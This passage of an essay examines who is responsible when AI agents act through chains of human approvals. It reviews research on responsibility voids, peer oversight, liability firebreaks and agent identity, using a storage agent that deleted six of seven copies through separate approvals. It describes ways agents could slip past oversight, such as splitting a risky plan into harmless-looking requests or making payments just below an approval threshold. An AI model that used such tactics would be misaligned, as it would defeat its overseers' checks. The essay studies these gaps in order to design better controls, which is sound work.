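In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents can form group agents the way people form corporations. In their example, one agent coordinates work on a financial report, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures and another analyses the trends. Together the agents produce a report that none could have produced alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a group might have judgments and goals that differ from those of its members. They also allow that agents may trade with one another, as people do in a market, without forming a group agent.

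The analogy with corporations describes what such a group can do, but it doesn't establish that the group could judge its options morally, as Pettit's conditions require. Tomašev and colleagues do not rely on blaming the group. They mention the problem of many hands as a reason accountability is hard to track, and propose tamper-proof logs that let overseers trace a harm back to the decision where it began. Each agent, and any agent it helped create, would also carry an identifier tied to a human or corporate owner, so in practice they would send the angry customer to a legal owner.

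In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox starts from the idea that only agents with some grasp of moral matters can be culpable. A company of humans gets that grasp from its members. He assumes that current AI agents have none to contribute, which some readers will dispute, but a company that includes them can still get it from its human members. He also claims that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that action, which requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about.

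The essay does not specify which roles are appropriate, which matters for approval chains. At the storage company, a human manager approved each of the six deletions. Each manager could apply her moral sense to losing one copy of seven, but none was in a position to apply it to keeping only one. If the relevant action is the reduction from seven copies to one, the six approvals may not have been enough to make the company culpable for it. The company might still be culpable for the earlier human decision to let an agent work in this way.

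Storrs-Fox thinks that mixed groups of humans and AI agents may often escape culpability, however bad their actions. He concludes that regulators and company leaders should make sure that humans hold the right positions in them. He also thinks there will often be reason to require, as far as possible, that AI agents act only as members of mixed groups. Applied to an approval chain, this naturally suggests that at least one person should judge the cumulative outcome before the agent brings it about.

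### Who bears the punishment

Courts cannot imprison a company, so they usually fine it, and the money comes from people. Shareholders, including those who bought their shares the week before the fine, lose some of the value of those shares. Employees may lose their jobs, possibly including the one who had asked for a running total. If the organization is a public hospital, the fine may reduce the money available for patients' care.

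Defenders of the view can answer that bearing the cost of a fine is different from being blamed. Shareholders gain when a company saves money on storage, so it is not obviously unfair that they lose when the saving goes wrong. This answer is much weaker for employees and fails for patients. A better answer is that there are ways to hold an organization responsible other than fining it. In Britain's infected blood scandal, the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. After the 2024 report on the scandal, the prime minister and the head of NHS England apologized on behalf of the state and the service. Storrs-Fox treats such apologies as a common way to acknowledge a group's guilt, though he accepts that victims may also demand compensation. An order to change the approval procedure would also avoid most of the harm to bystanders.

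Thompson worried that individuals would hide behind the organization. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecuting a company should not replace prosecuting culpable individuals, and it is normally preferable to try them together. For some offences, a director is also liable if the company's crime resulted from the director's consent, connivance or neglect. But Pettit argues that if nobody could hold companies responsible, people would have a reason to divide up their work so that no individual was ever clearly at fault.

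Both points are fair, but they depend on somebody investigating the individuals. A company can settle quickly and pay from its own funds, and the public may then lose interest. It is possible to blame both the company for its procedure and the manager who ignored a warning, provided that investigators examine both.

### Chains that cross several firms

The view is hardest to defend when the approvals come from different organizations. Suppose the seven copies belong to one retailer but sit with three storage providers, and a software supplier's agent manages them. Each provider in turn approves deleting a different two copies that the agent considers redundant. Each firm is a group agent, but the three providers and the software supplier share no goals or decision procedure. Storrs-Fox similarly argues that a company's left-handed employees are not a group agent merely because one can list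 them.

If each firm is held responsible for its own conduct, every provider can say what the managers said, that it approved a small change and knew nothing about the others. The problem of many hands then recurs among firms instead of people. Failure-to-prevent offences extend somewhat across company boundaries, because a contractor can be an associated person, but they again require an underlying crime. The identifiers that Tomašev and colleagues propose would show which firm owned each agent, but not which firm should have kept count of the changes.

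In partial reply, Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart also recognize a looser kind of collective, whose members have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organize to prevent harm. The retailer and its suppliers may well qualify, since they already have contracts with one another and could have added a clause requiring at least three copies. It is much less reasonable to expect this of firms that have never heard of each other and whose agents found one another through an online market.

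## The view that sometimes nobody is responsible

If no manager, company or group of companies is to blame for a harm, one might conclude that nobody is. People accept this more easily about an earthquake than about a loss that followed from six people's approvals.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void from fragmentation, which resembles it. In a void, no individual is responsible for some feature of what happened, while in fragmentation several people are responsible, but for different features. Braham and van Hees keep the conditions for responsibility from their earlier work (a free choice, a causal contribution and a chance to avoid contributing) but now apply them to each feature separately.

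Their example is an economics department choosing among Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The vote ends in a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice helped create the tie and could have voted for Charlie, so she is responsible for a theorist being hired. She is not responsible for a man being hired, since voting for Alice was the best way to prevent that. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for a man being hired but not for a theorist being hired, and only the chair is responsible for both.

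An approval chain usually produces fragmentation, and it also produces a void if the requests don't show the total. Each of the six managers is responsible for the deletion of a different copy, which is fragmentation. The most important feature of the outcome, though, is that fewer than three copies remain. All six are responsible for that if each expects the other five to approve, as in the earlier calculation. If each instead has good reason to think that hers is the only request, nobody is responsible for it. Each then considers only one situation, in which at least six copies survive whatever she does, so refusing gives her no better chance of avoiding a part in a disaster.

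Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void, because it comes from beliefs that are justified but false. They had earlier argued that such voids arise in committees only under rather peculiar conditions, but they do not find that argument very convincing elsewhere. Committee members at least know that other people are voting, but an agent that sends six separate requests to six people routinely creates those peculiar conditions.

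Braham and van Hees prove that every procedure allows some combination of choices that ends in a void or in fragmentation, unless one person is a dictator, who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do. The proof covers chains of individual decisions as well as votes, provided there are at least three possible outcomes. It does not mean that every decision made without a dictator goes wrong.

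They would rather accept fragmentation, but it has drawbacks. To decide whether one person is more responsible than another, we have to compare the moral importance of different features, and anyone who wants to escape blame can dispute the comparison. People can also end up responsible for things they oppose. On this account, people in Florida and New Hampshire who voted for Ralph Nader in 2000 are responsible for George W. Bush's victory because they could have voted for Al Gore, even though most of them held political views far from Bush's.

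### Two factories and a river

Computer scientists often use a stricter test. They start from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed and criticized in 1969: a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean that she had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what anyone else did. An agent that had such a strategy but did not prevent the outcome is counterfactually responsible for it.

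*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the test with two factories beside a river in which 15 kg of a pollutant kills the fish. In each case, both factories dump all the pollutant they have. If factory A has 20 kg and factory B has 10 kg, only A is responsible, because A could have saved the fish by holding back and B could not. If each has 10 kg, either could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same moment, neither could have been sure of saving the fish, so neither is responsible.

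The last case changes if A decides first and B sees what A did. B is now responsible if A holds back and B dumps. But if A dumps, nobody is responsible, even if B holds back and A kills the fish alone. Most of us would blame A. Under the test, A is not responsible because B might still have dumped, so A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival by holding back. Some of the responsibility gaps in this literature result more from requiring a guarantee than from the number of people involved.

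The same method works for the seven copies. Six managers can approve or refuse in 64 combinations, and a fault then destroys the data in seven of them, the one where all approve and the six where exactly one refuses. If the managers decide simultaneously, none of them can guarantee the two refusals needed to save the data, so nobody is responsible in any of the seven cases. If they decide in turn and see the earlier decisions, then after one refusal every later manager can save the data by refusing too. This leaves only two cases in which nobody is responsible, those where the first five managers all approve. Jiang and Naumov compare setting an order to putting up a "give way" sign, which settles in advance which driver will be responsible for a collision.

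### Responsible for the gap

When nobody is counterfactually responsible for a harm, Jiang and Naumov ask who could have prevented that gap in responsibility. They call an agent second-order responsible if it could have guaranteed that, if the harm occurred, somebody would be counterfactually responsible for it. Factory A is second-order responsible when it dumps its 20 kg first, because if it had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them.

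They also give a less formal example, in which nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the chair assigned the paper to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. Otherwise, the chair is responsible for leaving no reviewer responsible.

Suppose all six managers approve in turn, knowing the minimum and the earlier decisions. Each of the first five is second-order responsible, because her refusal would have left a later manager able to save the data. The sixth is not, since five approvals have already taken the store below three copies. (The model lets managers only approve or refuse. It leaves out the warning by which the sixth manager could still have saved the data.)

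We can repeat the question at higher orders. If three factories each hold 20 kg and decide in turn whether to dump it, and the first one dumps, nobody is first- or second-order responsible, but the first factory is third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible at order *n* or lower.

This does not eliminate voids in the moral sense. A high-order responsible agent could have put someone in a position to assign accountability, but failing to do so is very different from causing the loss. Her fault is closer to that of a person who designs a bad procedure, and we may want to change the procedure rather than blame her for the lost data.

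A company may find it very hard to check in advance whether, under a given procedure, responsibility up to order *d* covers every harmful combination of decisions. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for Π₂ₔ₊₁, a level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, the company has to determine whether a statement with 2*d* + 1 alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" is true. For *d* = 1, the statement has three layers: for every harmful combination, there is an agent with another option such that, for every later response, the harm does not occur. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such problems.

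In practice, this matters for large and irregular procedures. A person can check the 64 combinations of six approvals by hand, but 40 approvals have about a trillion. The seven copies would be easy to check even with many more managers, because the checker only has to follow the running count. A long plan in which backups, permissions and settings interact may have no such shortcut, so the company may be unable to prove, before the plan runs, that somebody will be responsible at a low order for whatever goes wrong.

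### One decider or several

Sometimes the difficulty is that more than one agent is counterfactually responsible for the same outcome. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025). In their example, the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure and each can blame the other.

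The same rule can produce either a gap or diffusion among the six managers. If all six approve in turn, nobody is counterfactually responsible. If the first refuses and the other five approve, the company still loses the data, but all five are responsible because a second refusal from any of them would have prevented the loss.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can avoid diffusion only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, every path reaches a point where some agent can dictate the result, though different paths may lead to different agents. Their example is a colonial assembly that passes a bill and sends it to either the governor or the king. The governor can return it to the assembly or pass it to the king, and whoever receives it last decides alone. If a procedure has only two agents and no diffusion, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

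Avoiding diffusion requires a dictator because counterfactual responsibility depends on power. If control over the result remains divided, then on some path two agents could each have changed the result and neither did. But a dictator is not sufficient. Congress counts as one under the US Constitution because it can reject any bill or override any veto, yet diffusion still occurs when it lets a veto stand.

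To avoid diffusion, the storage company would have to bring the whole matter to one person who could still choose between keeping three copies and keeping one. This resembles naming an owner in advance, except that a company can name an owner without giving her the power to decide.

The theorem covers only decisions that agents make in turn, knowing all the earlier moves. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. But with three or more voters, no single voter can guarantee either result, so by the counterfactual test no voter is ever responsible for the outcome.

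Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. They look for procedures with "*k*-oversight", in which at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, one faulty or malicious agent can cause harm only if a second agent fails to prevent it.

In one of their examples, six factories stand around three lakes. Each factory must dump one portion of pollutant into one of two lakes, and four portions kill the fish in a lake. If a single AI agent chooses for all six factories, it can spread the portions evenly, so it alone is responsible if the fish die. If instead one agent chooses for the first three factories and another for the last three, each can put one portion into each lake, and the other can then add at most two to any lake. Either agent can therefore save all the fish, so both are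 responsible if any die.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. They also give an algorithm that finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the procedure. This is compatible with Jiang and Naumov's result, because the algorithm starts from a complete map of the procedure's possible states, which can be enormous for a long plan.

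Their method suggests that the company would do better to give each storage manager one level of the running count instead of one copy. One manager would decide every request that arrives while seven copies exist, another every request that arrives while six exist, and so on down to three. The agent would need approvals from five different managers to leave only two copies, and each of them could have stopped the decline at her level. All five would then be counterfactually responsible for a loss, and the company would need one fewer manager than before.

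That number overstates the arrangement's benefit. The first four managers could have guaranteed the data's safety only by refusing harmless deletions that saved money. Braham and van Hees would ask whether we could reasonably demand this, but the definition Mohsen and Naumov use has no such condition. Its more important benefit is that one manager would see every request to go below three copies, including any the agent repeated after a refusal.

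Responsible agents in these models need not be people. Mohsen and Naumov recommend peer oversight, in which AI agents check one another's work. If Storrs-Fox is right that current AI agents lack moral understanding, there could be nobody to blame for a harm that either of two such agents could have prevented.

### One chain and several verdicts

Mohsen and Naumov compare the counterfactual test with some alternatives. Suppose three people vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat, and all three vote yes. None of them could have guaranteed the cat's survival, so none is counterfactually responsible, but most people would say that all three are responsible. All three are also responsible under a "best-effort" test, because each could have done more to save the cat by voting no.

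The table applies five tests to the case in which all six managers know the minimum and approve. They decide in turn and see the earlier decisions, except in the last row, where they decide at the same time because the best-effort test applies only to simultaneous choices.

| What makes an agent responsible | Who is responsible for the loss |
|---|---|
| She could have guaranteed that the data would survive | Nobody |
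| She could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any loss | The first five |
| She removed the last chance of avoiding the loss | The fifth |
| She belongs to a smallest group that could have prevented the loss | Any two managers, in fifteen possible pairs |
| She did not make her best effort to prevent the loss | All six |

The claim that nobody is responsible is hard to assess until we know which test the speaker is using. Someone designing a procedure can use the counterfactual test to find the points at which no single agent can stop a harm. The test is much less useful for deciding whom to blame, because by that test none of the three people who voted to kill the cat would be to blame.

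### The accountability horizon

A far more sweeping claim comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*. They say they have proved that, above a certain level of AI autonomy, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility among individual agents exists. An acceptable division has to meet four conditions:

- An agent bears responsibility only for outcomes on which it had a causal effect.
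- No agent's share is larger than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given its own action.
- At least one agent's share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns feedback loops in which humans and AI agents influence one another. For each AI agent in a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest product is *L*, and the number of agents in the smallest loop is *c*. They argue that, for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − *L*. Together the agents can then carry at most *c*(1 − *L*) of the responsibility, which is less than all of it if *L* is above 1 − 1/*c*.

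That threshold is called the "accountability horizon". For a loop of three agents, it is 2/3. If *L* is 0.7, the three agents together can carry at most 90% of the responsibility, and the remaining 10% belongs to nobody.

Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each AI agent's behaviour mixes a human-aligned policy with an autonomous one, and that each loop settles into a single equilibrium. They exempt one-way review, in which people check an AI agent's output and the agent does not adapt to their answers. The agent that sent six requests it had fixed in advance arguably falls under this exemption, although the seven copies are a clear example of missing responsibility. An agent that revises its plan after each answer forms a loop of two with its approver, and the threshold for a loop of two is 1/2.

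The proof does not support the headline, because its conditions already contradict each other in ordinary careless driving and the contradiction is therefore not specific to autonomous AI. For example, a driver might speed on an empty road, knowing that she has a 1% chance of skidding into a wall, and then hit it. Nobody else is involved, and there is no AI and no loop. Her share of responsibility cannot exceed 1% under the second condition, but it must be 100% under the fourth.

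This also undermines the claim that acceptable divisions always exist below the threshold. That claim requires the foreseen probabilities to add up to at least 1, and Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to the NESS test to show this. But the NESS test only identifies which acts were causes, and it doesn't make the probabilities add up to 1.

The step that introduces autonomy is also doubtful, because we can foresee a result without being able to predict what an AI agent will do. If a trading system loses money on 95 days in 100, and its agents' choices make little difference, everybody can foresee a loss with roughly 95% confidence. The main theorem relies on a lemma that omits the outcome's overall probability, although a bound in the appendix includes it.

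Tibebu and Shemtaga also exclude everybody outside the loop, arguing that an outsider's action does not change the equations that govern the agents inside it. But it can change the values that enter those equations. A manager who sets a trading limit in the morning affects what the agents do all day, even if she never hears from them. Excluding such people, who may include whoever designed the approval procedure, makes responsibility rare by assumption.

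The computer experiments do not resolve these problems. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random systems and found no exceptions to the theorem, but they calculated the missing responsibility with the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that the experiments check the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems. The paper is a preprint with no indication of peer review, so readers have to judge the proof themselves.

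The defensible part of this view is close to Thompson's more modest point that the blame individuals deserve may be smaller than the harm. He did not ask for percentages that add up to 100, so he had no contradiction to explain. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves say the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have helped cause the outcome.

### Whether a gap is a problem

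The philosopher Peter Königs, who wrote the 2022 article *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?*, doubts that responsibility gaps matter much. Tibebu and Shemtaga class him as a "deflationist", someone who thinks existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. They also cite Daniel Tigard, who proposes a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong. Königs was writing about autonomous machines, but one can raise the same doubt about chains of human approvals.

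Braham and van Hees give an everyday example of a responsibility void that helps the sceptics. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Each is responsible for where she went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had a choice that made it less likely. They can make a better arrangement next time without blaming anyone. A sceptic could similarly tell the storage company to add a running count and settle who bears the loss, neither of which requires anyone to be to blame.

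Braham and van Hees reply that some coordination failures are serious. They cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who describes one among sharecroppers in India and argues that it is a source of poverty. If a harm is serious, they say, a procedure without voids gives decision-makers a reason to prevent it from recurring. But the sharecroppers would themselves benefit from a better arrangement, and it is not obvious that blaming one of them would help bring it about.

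Braham and van Hees also fear that voids would let culpable managers escape after corporate disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the Volkswagen emissions scandal. But if the managers were culpable, there was no void. The danger is that a company will claim a void where there was none. That is a good reason to investigate carefully before accepting the claim, but someone who doubts that voids exist can agree with it.

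The sceptics' view is harder to defend when we consider what people do before the loss. The two friends gained nothing by leaving the meeting place open, whereas a company may gain a great deal by dividing a risky decision into six harmless-looking ones. If this leaves nobody to blame, the company has a reason to do it again, as Pettit warned. Königs's doubt is therefore more persuasive when a gap arises by accident than when the people who divided up the approvals profited from the result.

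## The view that one owner should be named before the plan runs

Before the agent deletes anything, the storage company could partly settle who is responsible by naming an outcome owner, one person who answers for the cumulative outcome no matter who approves each step. If the company names its head of storage, the six managers may still decide on one deletion each, but she has to make sure that at least three copies remain.

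Naming an owner doesn't mean she is to blame for every loss, since on Goodin's account she may do her duty and still fail through bad luck. But it makes keeping count clearly her job, so the company knows whom to ask first for an explanation after a loss.

### Appointing a designer instead of looking for one

Thompson admitted that individual blame may not account for all of the harm, which led him to a similar idea. The organization's structure often explains the rest, so an investigator could look for whoever designed it. Thompson expects this search to run into the problem of many hands again, because an organization's design often grows out of many decisions, and failures to decide, over a long period. Perhaps no one who noticed a defect had the power to fix it. At the storage company, one employee may have written the approval form when people still deleted copies by hand, another may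 have connected the agent to it years later, and a third may have chosen a repair program that needs three copies.

Thompson focuses on preventing future failures, an approach he calls "prospective design responsibility". Investigators still find out who did what, but mainly to tell individual mistakes from structural defects. The organization then names overseers, who monitor its structure and either change it or recommend changes. If they neglect these duties and another disaster follows, we will know whom to blame, however many people contributed to it. Thompson wants new offices for this work rather than extra duties for existing staff. He admits the irony of answering the problem of many hands by adding more, but the new officials would have precise duties and no others.

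In the longer 2017 version of the argument, Thompson says that overseers should be independent and knowledgeable. An overseer who meets both requirements cannot plead the classic excuses of compulsion and ignorance. But much of the relevant knowledge comes from working inside the organization for years and making friends there, and those friends are harder to judge.

In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The disaster shows what can happen when no single owner is named beforehand. Several government agencies oversaw drilling, but none had overall authority. The main agency had to both promote and regulate the industry, and the government later split it into three. The workers on the rig did not know who was in charge when it exploded.

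Thompson also discusses the National Intelligence Director, a post the United States created after the September 11 attacks. The director was personally responsible for coordinating the intelligence agencies but never received the necessary authority over budgets and staff. That authority fell well short of the undivided power that the theorem on diffusion requires.

Thompson's overseer and an outcome owner have different jobs. The overseer would ask why the approval form has no running total, whereas the head of storage, as outcome owner, needs to know how many copies exist this morning. Applying Thompson's argument to a single plan therefore extends it. The two jobs still depend on each other, because an owner who finds that the form omits the count needs somebody who can change the form.

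### Building the role

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents can delegate tasks to one another, describes many of the mechanisms that an outcome owner would need when agents do the work. It treats delegation as transferring authority and assigning responsibility as well as dividing up a task. The proposal below combines these mechanisms with Thompson's argument for named individuals. It adds that one person should be in charge of the total and be shown that total throughout.

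The company names a person, not a department, as the owner before the agent receives any permissions. It then has to say what she owns. Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If a result is too vague to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the delegator splits the task further until each piece can be checked.

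This is good advice for each piece, but it would not have saved the database. Tasks like "Delete copy A" are easy to check, and all six deletions were verified, but together they produced an unacceptable result. The owner therefore needs a condition on the whole plan, such as "at least three copies at all times", and a list of states that the agent must not produce even if the condition holds, such as three copies on one disk or three copies of an empty file. She won't think of every bad state in advance, so the list can't replace her judgment, but it gives the software something to check when she isn't watching.

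Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that organizations write their permission rules as code and verify them before use, so that many separate grants together don't violate the system's "safety invariants", the conditions that must always hold. The minimum of three copies is one such invariant.

The next element is a running total of the copies that will remain after all approved deletions are carried out. The storage team told all six managers that there were seven copies, which was the number on disk. It should have subtracted the deletions that managers had approved but the agent had not yet carried out. If *c* copies exist and *p* approved deletions are pending, the total is *c* − *p*. After four approvals the total is 7 − 4 = 3, and a fifth approval would reduce it to 2, although all seven copies are still on disk.

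The software also has to handle requests one at a time. Suppose *c* − *p* is 4 and two managers approve deletions at the same moment. Each sees that her deletion would leave three copies, but together they leave two. Banks deal with the same problem in shared accounts by processing withdrawals in turn.

Many plans cannot be tracked with a single number. For example, an agent that reorganizes a company's purchasing may change suppliers, spending limits and access rights over several months. The owner could instead see a description of how things will differ from the start once every approved step takes effect. The starting point has to stay fixed, because a comparison with last week will nearly always show only a small change.

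An owner who sees the total must also be able to act on it. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers: if an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, the system cancels active permissions all along the delegation chain. The owner should have the same power, without having to persuade six managers first. But cancelling permissions can't restore what has already been deleted. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving agents in high-stakes areas access only for the duration of the immediate task. For irreversible steps, the natural extension is to withhold access until the owner grants it.

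They also call for an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom. A bare list of approvals could end up like Huang's 47 green lights, so each entry should also contain the total at the time and the information the approver saw. An investigator could then tell whether the approver approved a count of two or only the word "redundant".

Owners take holidays and change jobs. Tomašev and colleagues describe contracts that name a backup agent, which takes over automatically if the first agent misses a deadline. Human owners need a comparable rule. An owner's successor should receive the current total and the list of pending approvals, and accept both in writing. Until then, the agent should make no irreversible changes. Without such a rule, the agent could delete the fifth copy on Monday, when the old owner's responsibility had ended on Friday and the new owner's didn't begin until Tuesday.

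The last element is final acceptance. Tomašev and colleagues treat verification as the event that closes a task, releases payment and establishes who is liable. They propose an "optimistic" procedure, in which a task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period and posts a bond. If somebody discovers an error after that, the agent's reputation suffers, but the agent may owe nothing. This procedure works poorly for a loss of spare copies, which nobody notices until a fault occurs, perhaps a year later. The owner should accept the plan only after a test, such as a recovery from the remaining copies, because the lack of a challenge during the dispute period is weak evidence that the plan worked.

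### The liability firebreak

Suppose the retailer that owns the database asks its personal assistant agent, A, to cut storage costs. A passes the job to a planning agent, B, which hires a third agent, C, to delete files. The retailer's employees have never heard of C and cannot reasonably be expected to audit it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that such chains leave an "accountability vacuum" between the person's intention and the final action.

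In the basic arrangement, if A hires B, B hires C, and C causes a loss, A claims from B, and B then tries to recover the money from C. Each agent is accountable for the whole task it accepted and can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor, so its accountability depends on how broad that task was. An agent that accepts "cut storage costs without endangering the data" is accountable for how many copies are left, while one that accepts only "delete copy A" is accountable only for that copy. If the delegator splits the job into six tasks before handing it out, six agents are each accountable for their own task, and none is accountable for the combined result.

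Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose liability firebreaks, on the analogy of the cleared strips that stop a forest fire from spreading. A contract fixes certain points in the chain in advance. An agent that reaches one must do one of two things:

1. Accept full liability for everything that happens downstream, which in effect insures the user against failures by other agents.
2. Stop, and ask the human principal for an updated transfer of authority.

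They describe the liability that an agent accepts as "non-transitive". This fits the basic arrangement if it means that an injured user only has to pursue the agent at the firebreak, and that agent can still pursue its own contractors. They also want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database.

Accepting liability is useful only if the party that accepts it can pay. An AI agent normally owns nothing, and a court cannot order it to compensate anyone. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to place a financial stake in escrow before starting work, which guarantees that some money is available. But somebody has to supply that money, and a stake large enough to cover the loss can cost more to hold than the plan saves. In the earlier example, each deletion saves $500, the whole plan saves $3,000, and losing the data costs $10 million. A $3,000 stake would cover 0.03% of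 the loss. A $10 million stake would cover all of it, but if tying up money costs 5% a year, holding that stake for one month would cost about $42,000, or about fourteen times the saving.

Responsibility for the agent has to rest with a legal person, such as the company that sells it, the company that uses it, or an insurer. That person has to agree to this before the agent reaches the firebreak. Otherwise, the agent has made a promise on behalf of somebody who may deny it.

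Making one AI agent the manager of another does not help either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. In the first, Claude lost money over a month through a series of small decisions, such as selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO". Results in its own offices improved substantially, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A supervising agent may be good at tracking the money, but a human organization still bore the loss.

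The agent also shouldn't choose between accepting unlimited liability and stopping. An agent without assets has nothing to lose by accepting liability, whereas stopping delays its task, so an agent trying to finish quickly would accept every time. A sensible rule would let it proceed only if a named legal person has already agreed to cover losses of that size, and would require it to stop before any irreversible step that breaks the owner's limits. The proposal doesn't include this rule, but it follows fairly directly from the demand for stricter firebreaks where mistakes are permanent.

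Stopping helps only if the agent then asks the right question. If it stops before the fifth deletion and asks one of the managers whether it may delete a redundant copy, the result is another approval of the kind that caused the loss. The request must state the outcome ("two copies will remain, and repair needs three"), and it must go to the owner, who will remember her earlier answers. Firebreaks also have to be fairly rare. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people asked to verify too many small steps may start approving them without much thought.

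Firebreaks are most attractive in chains that cross several firms, such as when three storage providers hold the retailer's copies. If the retailer's contract with the software supplier contains a firebreak, the supplier must either accept liability for the combined result at all three providers or ask the retailer before going further. The supplier has assets to cover that liability, and because its agent handles all the deletions, it is much better placed to keep count of them than any one provider.

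### Records that tie an agent to an owner

A firebreak works only if people can tell whose agent has reached it. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a four-layer identity scheme. One layer identifies the underlying model, another checks whether the agent behaves as that model should, and a third gives the agent a cryptographic identity so that others can verify the messages it signs. The fourth, delegation, ties the agent's actions to a human principal through an authorization that expires after a set time.

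The threats Ramil and colleagues consider include an owner who denies responsibility for what the agent did. A signed authorization makes denial much harder. They also consider agents that overspend their budget, use a permission they never received or keep acting after their time runs out. Their scheme covers only agents autonomous enough to act without human authorization, so it might not cover an agent that asks before every deletion. The same kind of record would still be useful there.

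The signature proves that someone with a particular cryptographic key authorized the agent. The scheme relies on the ways people already identify themselves online to connect that key to a person who can be telephoned or sued. Even a perfect identity record can't show that anyone accepted the total. The head of storage could sign a valid authorization for the agent, and all six deletions could fall within its scope and dates, without her ever having seen the count.

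An ownership record should therefore contain more than the name of a human owner or sponsor. It could also list the plan, its limits, the owner's deputy and the date the authorization expires. The expiry date is useful because, if the owner has to renew the authorization every month, the software can show her the running total and require her to accept it before renewing.

### Singapore's framework

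Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published unusually detailed advice for companies that use AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA issued version 1.5 on May 20, 2026, and updated it on June 5 after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, not a statute, and states that humans must remain accountable for agents, even though continuous human oversight of everything they do is impractical at scale.

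IMDA recognizes that accountability can become diffuse when different people and firms handle different stages of an agent's life cycle. It asks organizations to define responsibilities clearly, both internally and with outside vendors. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the internal responsibilities are divided among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams. This is helpful, but it doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for the running total, so a company following the advice would still do well to name a person for it.

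Mondaq reports that each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or a user. If the record leads to a supervising agent, somebody has to trace it further to reach a human. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists traceability to human users among the framework's recommendations, which suggests that the record is meant to lead to a human eventually.

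The framework also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the approvers are still effective. The new version suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. These measures could detect a manager who approves everything in two seconds, but they would not detect six careful managers who each spend ten minutes on one copy.

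IMDA warns that one mistake can grow as later steps build on it. For example, an inventory figure invented by an agent can lead to orders for far too much stock. IMDA also recommends procedures for managing changes to a system, because small changes can have disproportionately large effects. In an approval chain, however, there may be no mistake, and each change may have the small effect its approver expected.

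In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits some of its decisions biweekly. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%.

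This is a sensible way to decide how much freedom an agent should have on one request. But requests for system access are also in the lowest tier, and fifty harmless grants might together give one contractor access to most of the company. A reviewer who checks a sample of requests could find every one correct. An owner of the access rights as a whole would look at what each person can now reach. The same weakness affects thresholds, such as the arrangements IMDA mentions in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. An agent could make ten payments just below that amount unless the limit also applies to their sum.

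### The AI Act's division of roles

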